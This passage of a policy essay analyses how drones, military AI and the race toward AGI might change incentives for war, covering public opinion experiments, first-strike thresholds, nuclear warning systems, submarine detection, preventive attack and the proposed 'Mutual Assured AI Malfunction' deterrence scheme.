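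Walsh and Schulzke asked about an actual attack, which is much closer to starting a war than sending a drone over disputed land. Their respondents read a mock news story in which the United States planned to strike al Qaeda bases in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. They ran the experiment twice, with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and with 1,202 people recruited online. In the representative sample, many people supported the attack whichever version they read. Support was only slightly lower for paratroopers, and Walsh and Schulzke call the differences "modest".

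Even a modest difference in support may overstate the effect, because people can treat the choice of weapon as a clue about the conflict. Someone who reads that the military is sending drones may assume that the area is too dangerous for troops, and so imagine a different conflict from someone who reads about paratroopers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three experiments in which respondents believed that the weather had decided the choice, and support for drone strikes and ground troops no longer differed. By contrast, Shelby, in *Prone to Drone*, found that people thought drones were less risky than ground forces and were more willing to support force as a result.

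The experiments suggest that drones have a small effect, if any, on public support for attacks on militants. They are weak evidence about a large war with another state. Support for striking al Qaeda was already high, so drones had little room to raise it. The paratroopers in the story also faced a raid, not months of heavy fighting, and the difference in expected deaths between using drones and using troops would be much greater in an invasion.

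The behaviour of presidents looks more worrying. Political Violence at a Glance's *How Will Trump Wage War?* counts around 50 American drone strikes under George W. Bush and more than 500 under Barack Obama. It draws on *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017), which estimated each president's attitude to risk from the verbs he used. Obama was the more cautious of the two and relied heavily on drones, while Bush was more willing to send crewed aircraft.

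The tenfold rise in strikes doesn't show how much force drones added, because the drone fleet grew over those years and some of the strikes replaced attacks that pilots or special forces would otherwise have carried out. Drones added 100 strikes if Obama would have ordered 400 of the 500 anyway, but 450 if he would have ordered only 50. Nobody knows the real number, and a cautious president's preference for drones is consistent with either. The targets were also mostly armed groups with little ability to retaliate against the United States, so a president who sends a drone after militants in Yemen might still be very reluctant to bomb China.

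Erik Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make leaders readier to use force, but that drone incidents are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than similar incidents with crewed aircraft. His evidence includes wargames, surveys and archival case studies, according to Schleusener, who has written about the book. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News (*How drones are altering contemporary warfare*) that countries are "increasing the range of situations" in which leaders will use force. If he is right, drones could produce more strikes and clashes without producing more wars, unless each strike is counted as a war.

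### Cheaper war for the defender

Most versions of the casualty argument focus on the attacker, but machines also change what a defender or its allies can risk doing. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026, takes this into account in a game-theory analysis of a confrontation between major powers over a third country.

The dissertation identifies three ways autonomous weapons could make war more likely: by improving an attacker's chance of success, reducing the economic cost of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, but each would give America's rivals somewhat more reason to use force against a third country. To counter this, the dissertation recommends that the United States prioritise improving its own chance of winning and making mobilisation cheaper over reducing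 the economic cost of fighting. This would make an American promise to intervene more believable.

Cheaper war could prevent a war in some cases. Suppose Norland wants to seize a valley from Westland, a small country that Sudland has promised to defend. Norland would gain 8 if Sudland stayed out, but would lose 3 overall if Sudland fought. Intervening would be worth 10 to Sudland, but it would have to spend 6 on moving its army and 6 on fighting. Because that total of 12 is more than intervening is worth, Sudland would stay out, and Norland attacks because it knows this.

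If driverless convoys and drones stored in Westland cut the cost of moving the army to 3, the total falls to 9, so Sudland would keep its promise and Norland would leave the valley alone. But Norland can buy machines too. If they improve its result in a war with Sudland by 4, it would gain 1 by fighting, so it would attack anyway, and the war would be larger than one against Westland alone. Cheaper transport helps Sudland more than Norland, which has only a border to cross, while cheaper fighting helps both. That may be one reason to prioritise mobilisation.

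Machines could also make Sudland's promise less convincing. If Sudland stationed soldiers in Westland, Norland would have to kill them to take the valley, and their deaths would make it hard for Sudland to stay out of the war. Storing drones there would not have this effect. Lindsay adds that an opponent cannot tell whether a government sends machines because they work best or because it is unwilling to lose people. Walsh and Schulzke recount that during a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, a Chinese official told the Americans that their conduct in Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia showed that they lacked the will to fight. Opponents could draw the same conclusion about an ally that sends only robots.

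The RAND dissertation also includes a survey of public opinion in Russia. The use of robots had no significant effect on support for a hypothetical military intervention, and moral arguments had the most influence. This counts against the idea that people everywhere will welcome a war once machines do the fighting, though surveys can miss small effects. The result is weaker evidence about what the Kremlin would do, since the Russian government depends less on public approval than an elected one does.

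### The costs that machines leave in place

A large war would destroy many machines, and replacing them would cost money. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the manufacturer of the Valkyrie robotic fighter expected to build it for between $2 million and $5 million. At that price, an air force that lost 600 of them would lose no pilots but would need between $1.2 billion and $3 billion to replace the aircraft. Drones are often cheaper than the aircraft they replace. Lin-Greenberg compares a crewed reconnaissance plane at $17 million with a similarly capable Predator drone at just over $4 million, but he notes the objection that the drone's price excludes the support staff and infrastructure it also needs.

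Machines do not keep people out of a major war either. Russia and Ukraine both use enormous numbers of drones, and their soldiers still die in large numbers. Lindsay sees the war as evidence that drones can intensify a contest of endurance rather than replace it. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that a war for survival between technological equals will escalate until both sides need large numbers of people. If that is right, the casualty argument applies best to limited strikes and to wars against much weaker states. It is less convincing for a war between great powers, unless their leaders wrongly expect machines to do all the fighting.

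An enemy that cannot kill soldiers may attack civilians instead, so Gartzke doubts that a war that starts without loss of life will stay that way. Lindsay cites research finding that militants who come under drone attack tend to attack civilians more often. A state with missiles could do far more damage than militants, and it could also attack shipping or power stations, so the aggressor's population would suffer even if its army did not.

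The war with Iran shows that a war can hurt a leader politically even without heavy losses in a ground campaign. The United States has relied mainly on aircraft and missiles, but Trump and Vance still thought the war had probably hurt their party in the midterm elections. Voters can object to a war's length, financial cost or effect on the economy, as well as to military deaths.

These remaining losses restrain a government only if it expects them. Suppose machines cut Norland's military losses from 0.2 to 0.1, but Sudland's missiles would do another 0.1 of damage to Norland's cities. Norland's total loss would still be 0.2, so a cabinet that counts both will demand no more of the pass than before. But if the cabinet counts only military losses, it will expect to lose less in a war and demand a larger share. It may then attack if Sudland refuses, and learn of the damage to its cities only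 when the missiles land.

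## Incentives to strike first in a crisis

Norland's cabinet has so far considered war because it wanted the pass. In a crisis, a government that wants nothing from its enemy may still attack because it fears the enemy is about to. Military AI could add to this fear by shortening the warning of an attack and exposing the weapons a state needs to retaliate. It could also ease the fear by improving warning or making those weapons harder to find.

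### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he guesses what the burglar is thinking. Two states are in the same position if a surprise attack would bring an advantage.

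This suggests that each side's fear increases the other's, so that small suspicions grow into large ones. Schelling found that this doesn't happen if both sides are rational and each knows how likely the other is to attack without good reason, for example by accident. In his game, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attacks 0. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking without good reason, both still do better by waiting. If one side's chance is 80 per cent, the other does better by attacking. The first side expects this, so it attacks too. Fear adds nothing to the danger unless at least one side's chance is above 50 per cent, in which case war is certain.

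Fear can build gradually between two nervous armed people, because each one's nerves make the other more likely to shoot. Schelling showed that imperfect warning systems can have the same effect on calm, rational governments. A radar operator can miss a bomber, or mistake a seagull for one and set off "retaliation" against a country that hasn't attacked. With the same radar, operators who react to less evidence will miss fewer bombers but raise more false alarms. If one country becomes more afraid and tells its operators to react sooner, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a good reason to react sooner too.

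### A threshold for striking first

Suppose a government would lose nothing if peace held, *F* if it struck first and *S* if the enemy struck first. If *p* is the chance that the enemy will attack, waiting has an expected loss of *pS*. Striking first looks better when *F* is less than *pS*, or:

*p* > *F* / *S*

If *S* is 100 and *F* is 60, the government strikes only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 per cent likely. Suppose new technology lets it destroy more of the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate with them, so that *F* falls to 30. The threshold then falls to 30 per cent. A government that puts the chance of attack at 40 per cent would wait in the first case and strike in the second, even though the enemy is no more hostile.

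Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, derived this threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and called it the "critical risk". He used it to criticise putting American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them by striking first, so they would hardly raise its *F*. But they would do great damage if the United States struck first, so they would raise the Soviet *S*. If *S* rises from 100 to 150 and *F* stays at 60, the threshold falls from 60 to 40 per cent, so missiles meant to deter a Soviet attack could make one more likely.

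Missile submarines have the opposite effect, because an enemy that strikes first cannot destroy them and so gains little. If *F* equals *S*, even a government that is certain it will be attacked has no reason to strike first.

One side's weakness lowers both sides' thresholds. If Norland's missiles become easier to find, Sudland loses less by striking first and Norland loses more by waiting. A crisis can lower the thresholds further by making peace costly. If Norland would lose 20 by backing down to avoid a war, its threshold becomes (*F* − 20) / (*S* − 20). With *F* at 30 and *S* at 100, the threshold falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

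### Shorter warning

A faster attack gives the defender less time to move its forces to safety, which makes surprise more valuable to the attacker and more damaging to the defender. It also gives leaders less time to check whether an alarm is real and makes them more likely to rely on snap judgements. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes the fear that a country could lose a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. A country that fears this might adopt launch on warning, firing while the enemy's missiles are still in flight, or let local commanders decide when to launch.

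Horowitz also notes, as a reason for doubt, that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so their plans allow for rushed decisions. This is less reassuring if the same command systems control both conventional and nuclear forces. A nuclear power facing a campaign like the American one in Iran, which struck many command-and-control targets, could see the strikes as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

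AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile from Norland takes 12 minutes to reach Sudland, and Sudland needs 5 minutes to confirm the launch and 4 to get its own launch order to its forces. Its leaders have 3 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the confirmation to 2 minutes, they have 6. They lose the extra time if Norland fires from closer in, so that its missiles arrive in 9 minutes.

### Exposed missiles and submarines

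Nuclear powers protect their weapons by putting them in hardened silos or by hiding them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that technology was undermining both methods. More accurate weapons can destroy silos, and better remote sensing can find weapons that used to be well hidden. AI could make hiding even harder by combining reports from drones, satellites and other sensors fast enough to follow moving targets.

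A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time, a mobile launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it, an area of up to 2,800 square kilometres, so knowing its last position is not enough. Horowitz points out that an attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at the same time, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the enemy was trying to hide them.

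Submarines are probably harder still to find, although some analysts expect this to change. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how satellites could spot submarines' wakes by radar, or use lasers to find submarines up to 200 metres down, and how underwater drones could then follow them. Horowitz doubts that such drones will soon have the power and communications to do this, and thinks that even watching the narrow passages submarines must use would take an enormous number of sensors.

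In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) compared quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics as ways to detect submarines. Sanchez found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, offered a real but gradual improvement, and sees no serious near-term threat to the submarines that can survive today.

Stefanick (2025) notes that American submarines can detect Russian and Chinese missile submarines more easily than those countries' submarines can detect American ones, and that Russian and Chinese submarine ports are fairly close to the territory of American allies. A small improvement in sonar could therefore worry China much more than the United States.

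Governments may also disagree about how exposed they are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so rivals are likely to judge the balance of power differently. Norland may think new software has cut its *F* to 30 when the true figure is still 60. It would then strike when its fear was too low to justify doing so.

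### Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine showed how exposed some strategic forces already are by launching 117 small drones from cargo trucks near four Russian air bases, two of them more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. It had smuggled the drones into Russia beforehand. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, the drones found and hit their targets using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft.

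Ukraine said its drone attack on Russia had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that Ukraine had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10, according to Air Data News' *Ukrainian drone attack on Russia reportedly destroyed a dozen planes, US says*. Three months later, The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) put the loss at about 20 per cent of Russia's combat-ready long-range bombers.

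AI was probably not the main reason the attack worked. Ukraine had planned it for more than 18 months. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) points out that armed forces often leave expensive aircraft in the open at a few well-known bases. Launching from nearby also left the defenders little time to react, and was a much cheaper way to reduce Russia's warning time than building a faster missile.

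The attack did not come close to disarming Russia. CSIS estimates that bombers account for only 586 of Russia's 2,832 strategic warheads, so losing every bomber would still have left about 2,250 warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. Russia showed no public sign of changing its nuclear posture, even though the attack met one of the conditions for nuclear use in its official doctrine.

This restraint is encouraging, but it came in unusual circumstances. Russia had been at war with Ukraine for years and did not have to fear a Ukrainian nuclear strike. If a nuclear rival had destroyed the same bombers during a crisis, Russian leaders might have thought that the rival's missiles would come next. A country with most of its nuclear weapons at a few air bases could also have lost much more of its arsenal in such an attack.

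Russia moved most of its remaining bombers to the Far East. This dispersal made them safer but less useful, because it can add 10,000 kilometres to a mission against Ukraine.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches. Petrov later said he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

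Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate his role, since senior officers and political leaders would still have had to order a launch. But an alarm was more believable then than in a calmer year, because relations with Washington were very tense and the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

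Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack that day is one in 10,000, an alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 100, that rises to about 91 per cent. A government that launches on a false alarm strikes first while believing that it is retaliating.

More time would probably have helped in 1983. Ground-based radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, and a few extra minutes would have let operators confirm that none were coming. Better data would also have helped if it had included a second view of the launch sites or a way to recognise the glare.

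It is less clear that AI would have recognised the glare. Horowitz notes that designers would have to train a warning system largely on simulated attacks, because there are no records of real ones. The simulations could easily leave out an odd reflection that nobody had thought of. A modern system that reasons about the wider situation might do better, since it could also take into account that five missiles would be a strange opening attack, though an enemy might try to deceive it.

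People might also trust a better warning system too much. Suppose an old system gives ten false alarms a decade and officers dismiss 99 per cent of them. They would then take one seriously every 100 years on average. If a new system gives only one false alarm a decade but officers dismiss just 80 per cent, they would take one seriously every 50 years, which is twice as often.

Horowitz expects this kind of overconfidence to be worst while a technology is new, and thinks people may later trust the technology too little. He also argues that states with secure second-strike forces are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. A country that expects to be able to retaliate after an attack has less need to act on an alarm that may be false.

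### Making both sides safer

Schelling's analysis implies that a state can gain by making its rival harder to surprise. He compares the two sides to business partners who don't trust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Similarly, a rich state might pay to improve a poorer rival's warning system. For instance, Norland could offer Sudland AI that recognises false alarms, though Sudland might suspect that Norland had hidden a flaw in it. However, Schelling warned that some improvements to warning systems could make both sides more likely to attack by mistake.

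Having more weapons can be safer. Suppose Norland and Sudland have 20 missiles each, and each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile. If Norland fires all its missiles at Sudland's, about 10 of Sudland's survive. With 200 on each side, about 100 survive, which is a much stronger deterrent. Schelling pointed out that worrying about surprise attack can therefore favor larger arsenals, contrary to the usual case for smaller ones.

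Decoys and dispersal also help retaliatory forces survive. But if Norland waits until a crisis to send its missile launchers out of their garages, Sudland may think Norland is preparing to attack. Submarines that are always at sea do not cause this alarm.

Another idea is an "active shield", a defence built so that its owner cannot use it to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists active shields among the more speculative ways for the United States to reassure its rivals about powerful AI.

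A purely defensive system can make striking first more attractive, depending on what it protects. Suppose both sides begin with an *F* of 60 and an *S* of 100, and Norland builds a missile defence over its cities. The defence works better against the few Sudland missiles that survive a Norland first strike than against a full attack, so Norland's *F* falls to 30 but its *S* falls only to 90. Its threshold drops from 60 to 33 per cent. If the defence instead protects only Norland's missiles, more of them survive a Sudland attack. Sudland's *F* then rises to, say, 80, and its threshold rises to 80 per cent. Protecting weapons is therefore usually better for crisis stability than protecting people, although this is hard to explain to the public.

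### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why states fail to settle disputes peacefully, doubts that even AGI would make a disarming strike reliable. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and intends the argument to include superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities.

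Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. AGI could reverse this only if it let a state destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop nearly all of them in flight.

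A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy. Suppose the target has 100 weapons and the chance of destroying each is independent of the others. The chance of destroying all of them then depends heavily on a figure that no one could measure beforehand:

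| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The target could also make the attack harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and using coin tosses to decide where to move its weapons, which even a superintelligent system could not predict. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries worried about their missile submarines being detected at sea could put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines cannot follow.

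Missile defence faces similar problems. An attacker can use decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether by smuggling bombs into the enemy's country. Smuggled bombs might preserve deterrence, but they would greatly weaken crisis stability, because they would give no warning and a government that found one might reasonably conclude that an attack had begun.

Fearon limits his claim to nuclear powers that protect their forces well. He accepts that AGI could reduce the damage an attacker should expect from retaliation, at least until the other side adapts. He considers a planned disarming strike unlikely and worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis. This fits the threshold, since *F* can fall from 60 to 30 and still be far from zero.

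States can also gain from striking first with conventional weapons. Chinese missiles already threaten American bases in the western Pacific, and Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he adds that the threat of hacking might discourage attacks, because a military that suspects intruders in its networks cannot be sure that any complicated operation will work.

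### The case against Fearon

Fearon's argument assumes that the target can adapt, but adapting may take too long. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class missile submarine. Construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI speeds up research, a rival might find a way to defeat a new submarine before it enters service. The target could deploy decoys or change patrol routes more quickly than it could build a new submarine, and the attacker would need time to build satellites and weapons. But the concern is serious for a country that relies on a single kind of nuclear force.

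Pimpale objects that disarming strikes have been prohibitively expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then build surveillance satellites and missile interceptors faster than its rival could add weapons.

His own figures make this look difficult. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. He then imagines a $100,000 interceptor, which would make defence much cheaper than attack. But the interceptor's price would have to fall a hundredfold to reach that level, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

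Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale examined the spending of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, and found that if AI made all their research, development and administration free, between 31 and 51 per cent of their costs would remain. AI could also make components and production cheaper, and he expects larger savings in the defence industry, but a tenfold fall would require those remaining costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. A dominant power might still manage this against a small arsenal, but it looks much less likely against Russia.

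The argument that a vulnerable arsenal is enough to deter an attack is convincing in peacetime but weaker in a crisis. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, describes optimists who think even such an arsenal has a large deterrent effect. In peacetime, an attacker would be giving up a tolerable peace and risking the loss of a city. In a crisis, a government may fear being attacked if it waits. For example, it might expect to lose 30 units of value by striking first and 100 if it is attacked. If peace were certain, it would not strike. If it sees a 40 per cent chance of being attacked, waiting has an expected loss of 40, so striking first looks better.

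### What leaders believe

Leaders will act on what they think AGI can do, even if Fearon is right about its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller makes this point in another chapter of the same collection, and Patell and Guest argue that American AI could provoke an attack even if the decisive advantage that rivals fear is impossible. Fear of a rival's future AI could lead to a preventive attack, but the danger is more immediate in a crisis. Pimpale expects governments that lose confidence in their nuclear forces to shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning, even if nobody has yet built the systems they fear.

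Secure forces reduce a state's incentive to strike first even when its enemy has false beliefs about them. Suppose Norland wrongly thinks it can disarm Sudland, and Sudland knows this. Sudland will think an attack more likely. But if it trusts its submarines to survive and knows that it cannot disarm Norland, it has little to gain by going first. With an *F* of 90 and an *S* of 100, it would wait even if it thought an attack was 80 per cent likely. Norland might still attack because of its false belief, but Sudland would not start the war out of fear.

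There is little direct evidence on how AI affects incentives to strike first. Horowitz thinks it is too early to judge empirically how AI affects nuclear stability, because armed forces have barely begun to use it in their nuclear systems. The early Cold War offers some reassurance. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had few long-range nuclear weapons, and many of them were vulnerable. Some American officials discussed attacking before it could build more, but the United States never attacked.

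## Attacking to stop a rival from gaining advanced AI

A government that doesn't expect to be attacked may still attack a rival because it thinks the rival will soon be much stronger. Some researchers fear that the approach of AGI could lead to such attacks, because AGI might shift power between states further and faster than any earlier technology.

### The commitment problem

Suppose Sudland is on course to build AGI first, and Norland expects to be much weaker afterwards. Both would gain if they could agree today on how to divide the mountain pass for good. But Sudland would have to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, and no court or police force could hold it to that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Patell and Guest apply the idea to AI. They cite a 2006 article by Robert Powell as the standard account of how commitment problems can cause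 war even between governments that know everything about each other.

Suppose war would cost each side 0.1 of the pass's value, and Norland's chance of winning is 0.5 now but will fall to 0.2. If Norland attacks now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4 of the pass. If it waits, Sudland could get 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, by fighting, so it will leave Norland 0.3 at most. Norland therefore attacks. Sudland would promise Norland 0.45 for ever to prevent this, because war now would bring Sudland only 0.4. But Norland knows that a stronger Sudland would break the promise.

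More generally, let *p* be Norland's chance of winning now, *d* the amount by which it will fall, and *a* and *b* the costs of war to Norland and Sudland. Attacking now is worth *p* − *a*. The best settlement that a stronger Sudland would still accept gives Norland *p* − *d* + *b*. Norland does better by attacking when:

*p* − *a* > *p* − *d* + *b*, which is the same as *d* > *a* + *b*

A shift of 0.3 is therefore enough to cause an attack when the two sides' combined costs of war are 0.2, but not when they are 0.4. The combined costs also equal the width of the bargaining range, so machines that reduce these costs would narrow that range and make smaller shifts in power dangerous too.

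The condition leaves out what Norland gains while it waits. Sudland can keep the peace during a twenty-year shift by giving up more of the pass, but a six-month shift would leave Norland little time to benefit from such concessions. Nuclear weapons make the condition harder to meet. A nuclear war would do far more harm than losing a mountain pass, so the condition could hold only if AGI threatened a state's survival or made retaliation ineffective, which Fearon doubts.

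Real governments would also be unsure that the shift was coming. Patell and Guest point out that America's rivals may doubt that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain such an advantage, or that it would use it to threaten their survival. If Norland had similar doubts about Sudland, and thought each of these three things had an independent one-in-two chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. Even a shift of 0.6 would then have an expected size of only 0.075, too small to justify a war with combined costs of 0.2.

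A leading state can therefore reduce the danger without removing all suspicion. Patell and Guest see two main obstacles to making its promises believable. A penalty for breaking a promise, such as a damaged reputation, may hardly matter to a country that has become overwhelmingly powerful. Its leaders may also change, or want different things once they have that power. The most convincing promises would make abuse difficult or impossible. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor that lacks the same rule. Rivals would still have to check that the United States had no other system without that rule.

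### When the risk would be highest

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, develop a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive war and consider three scenarios. They conclude that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They argue that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*).

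The size of the shift in power depends on economic growth and military advantage. A country whose economy doubled every few years could outspend its rivals on every kind of weapon. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the greatest danger is a permanent lead in inventing weapons, rather than any single weapon. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr replies that many advantages will take years to arrive, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the products. Mazarr also expects AI to advance unevenly, so that no country leads in everything at once.

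If one state's AI advances quickly, a rival has less time to catch up or negotiate. The usual explanation of how a state could gain a sudden lead is that AI would do AI research without human help, with each generation designing the next. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point. The lead might be short if a follower copied the leader's methods or stole its models, but Delaney notes that China has less computing power and might not keep up even with the same models.

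Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. A state that already has AGI knows that it works and may have better weapons to attack with, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison about preventive "attacks", a term that also covers a raid or sabotage that never grows into a war.

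A historical case supports both conclusions. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme and asked Moscow whether it would help stop it. The Soviet Union showed no interest, the United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The states considering force were established nuclear powers, and they decided to accept a new rival.

### Perception and the speed of development

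These variables are all beliefs about the future, and leaders will act on them even if they are wrong, as Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises with results consistent with this. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. But a more aggressive response need not be an attack, and participants in an exercise don't face the real risks of what they recommend. Clark argues that people who advise governments could make a preventive attack more likely by convincing leaders that AI will be extremely powerful.

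Mueller groups the ways to avert such attacks into three strategies. A state can protect its AI facilities by hardening, hiding or duplicating them, so that an attack looks likely to fail. It can threaten retaliation, though this works poorly against untraceable sabotage. Or it can make peace more attractive by sharing technology or being open about its work. The strategies can conflict, since hiding a data centre under a mountain makes it safer from bombs but harder for a worried rival to inspect.

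Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster development would help. Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Shortening that period would leave less time for mistakes. Once AGI exists, it could forecast how a blockade or sanctions would affect a crisis, and rivals who saw similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

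Brundage expects fast AI development to cause crises. He says companies already cut corners on safety to stay ahead, and governments would do the same with more dangerous systems. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

Kreps's case depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments and leading companies can follow one another's progress through published tests and computing power use, but she accepts that a country might gain by hiding its work while others are open. Competition probably makes secrecy more tempting. Her chapter also put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to outperform people at almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to his forecast. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that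 worry them both, because rivals would know little about each other's progress and have little time to learn more.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of preventive attack to create stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Because each state expects this, none should try.

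Sabotage could begin with something minor. Delaney arranges the options by severity:

1. Cyber attacks on data centres and training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model.
2. Sabotage that is hard to trace, such as paying criminals to cut cables.
3. Assassinations of leading researchers.
4. Missile strikes on data centres and power supplies.
5. Nuclear strikes, either on AI facilities or high in the atmosphere to disable electronics across a continent.

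Delaney also separates two claims that critics sometimes confuse. The first is a prediction that states will behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. The second is a recommendation that they try to make the arrangement more stable, for example by agreeing on inspections or putting data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people.

Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage "preemption", although it is preventive, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very reassuring, because five months after they published it, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

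A state may be unable to see the AI progress it wants to stop. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed at much lower cost than leading American ones, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them. Development may also move too fast for spies to follow, or be spread across many sites. Spying could also raise tensions, because spies who can watch a project can also steal from it.

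Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose one of a rival's 50 large AI projects is a bid for dominance. If analysts have a 90 per cent chance of recognising it and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others, they will flag about 0.9 dangerous projects and 2.5 harmless ones on average. Nearly three in four alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that inspections would improve the information governments have. They are right that governments would worry even without the proposal, but a government that has publicly threatened sabotage may feel obliged to act on evidence it would otherwise have kept checking.

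The threshold for attacking an AI project is hard to set because a project can grow a little every month, whereas a nuclear attack is a distinct event. Delaney notes that a state could exploit this by never taking a single step large enough to provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as one red line, but add that vague threats can also deter. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

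The example is of limited help because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether people still directed a laboratory's research or merely approved what its AI proposed. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that minor sabotage could warn a rival that it had crossed a line. That might work if the victim could tell a warning from the start of a larger attack.

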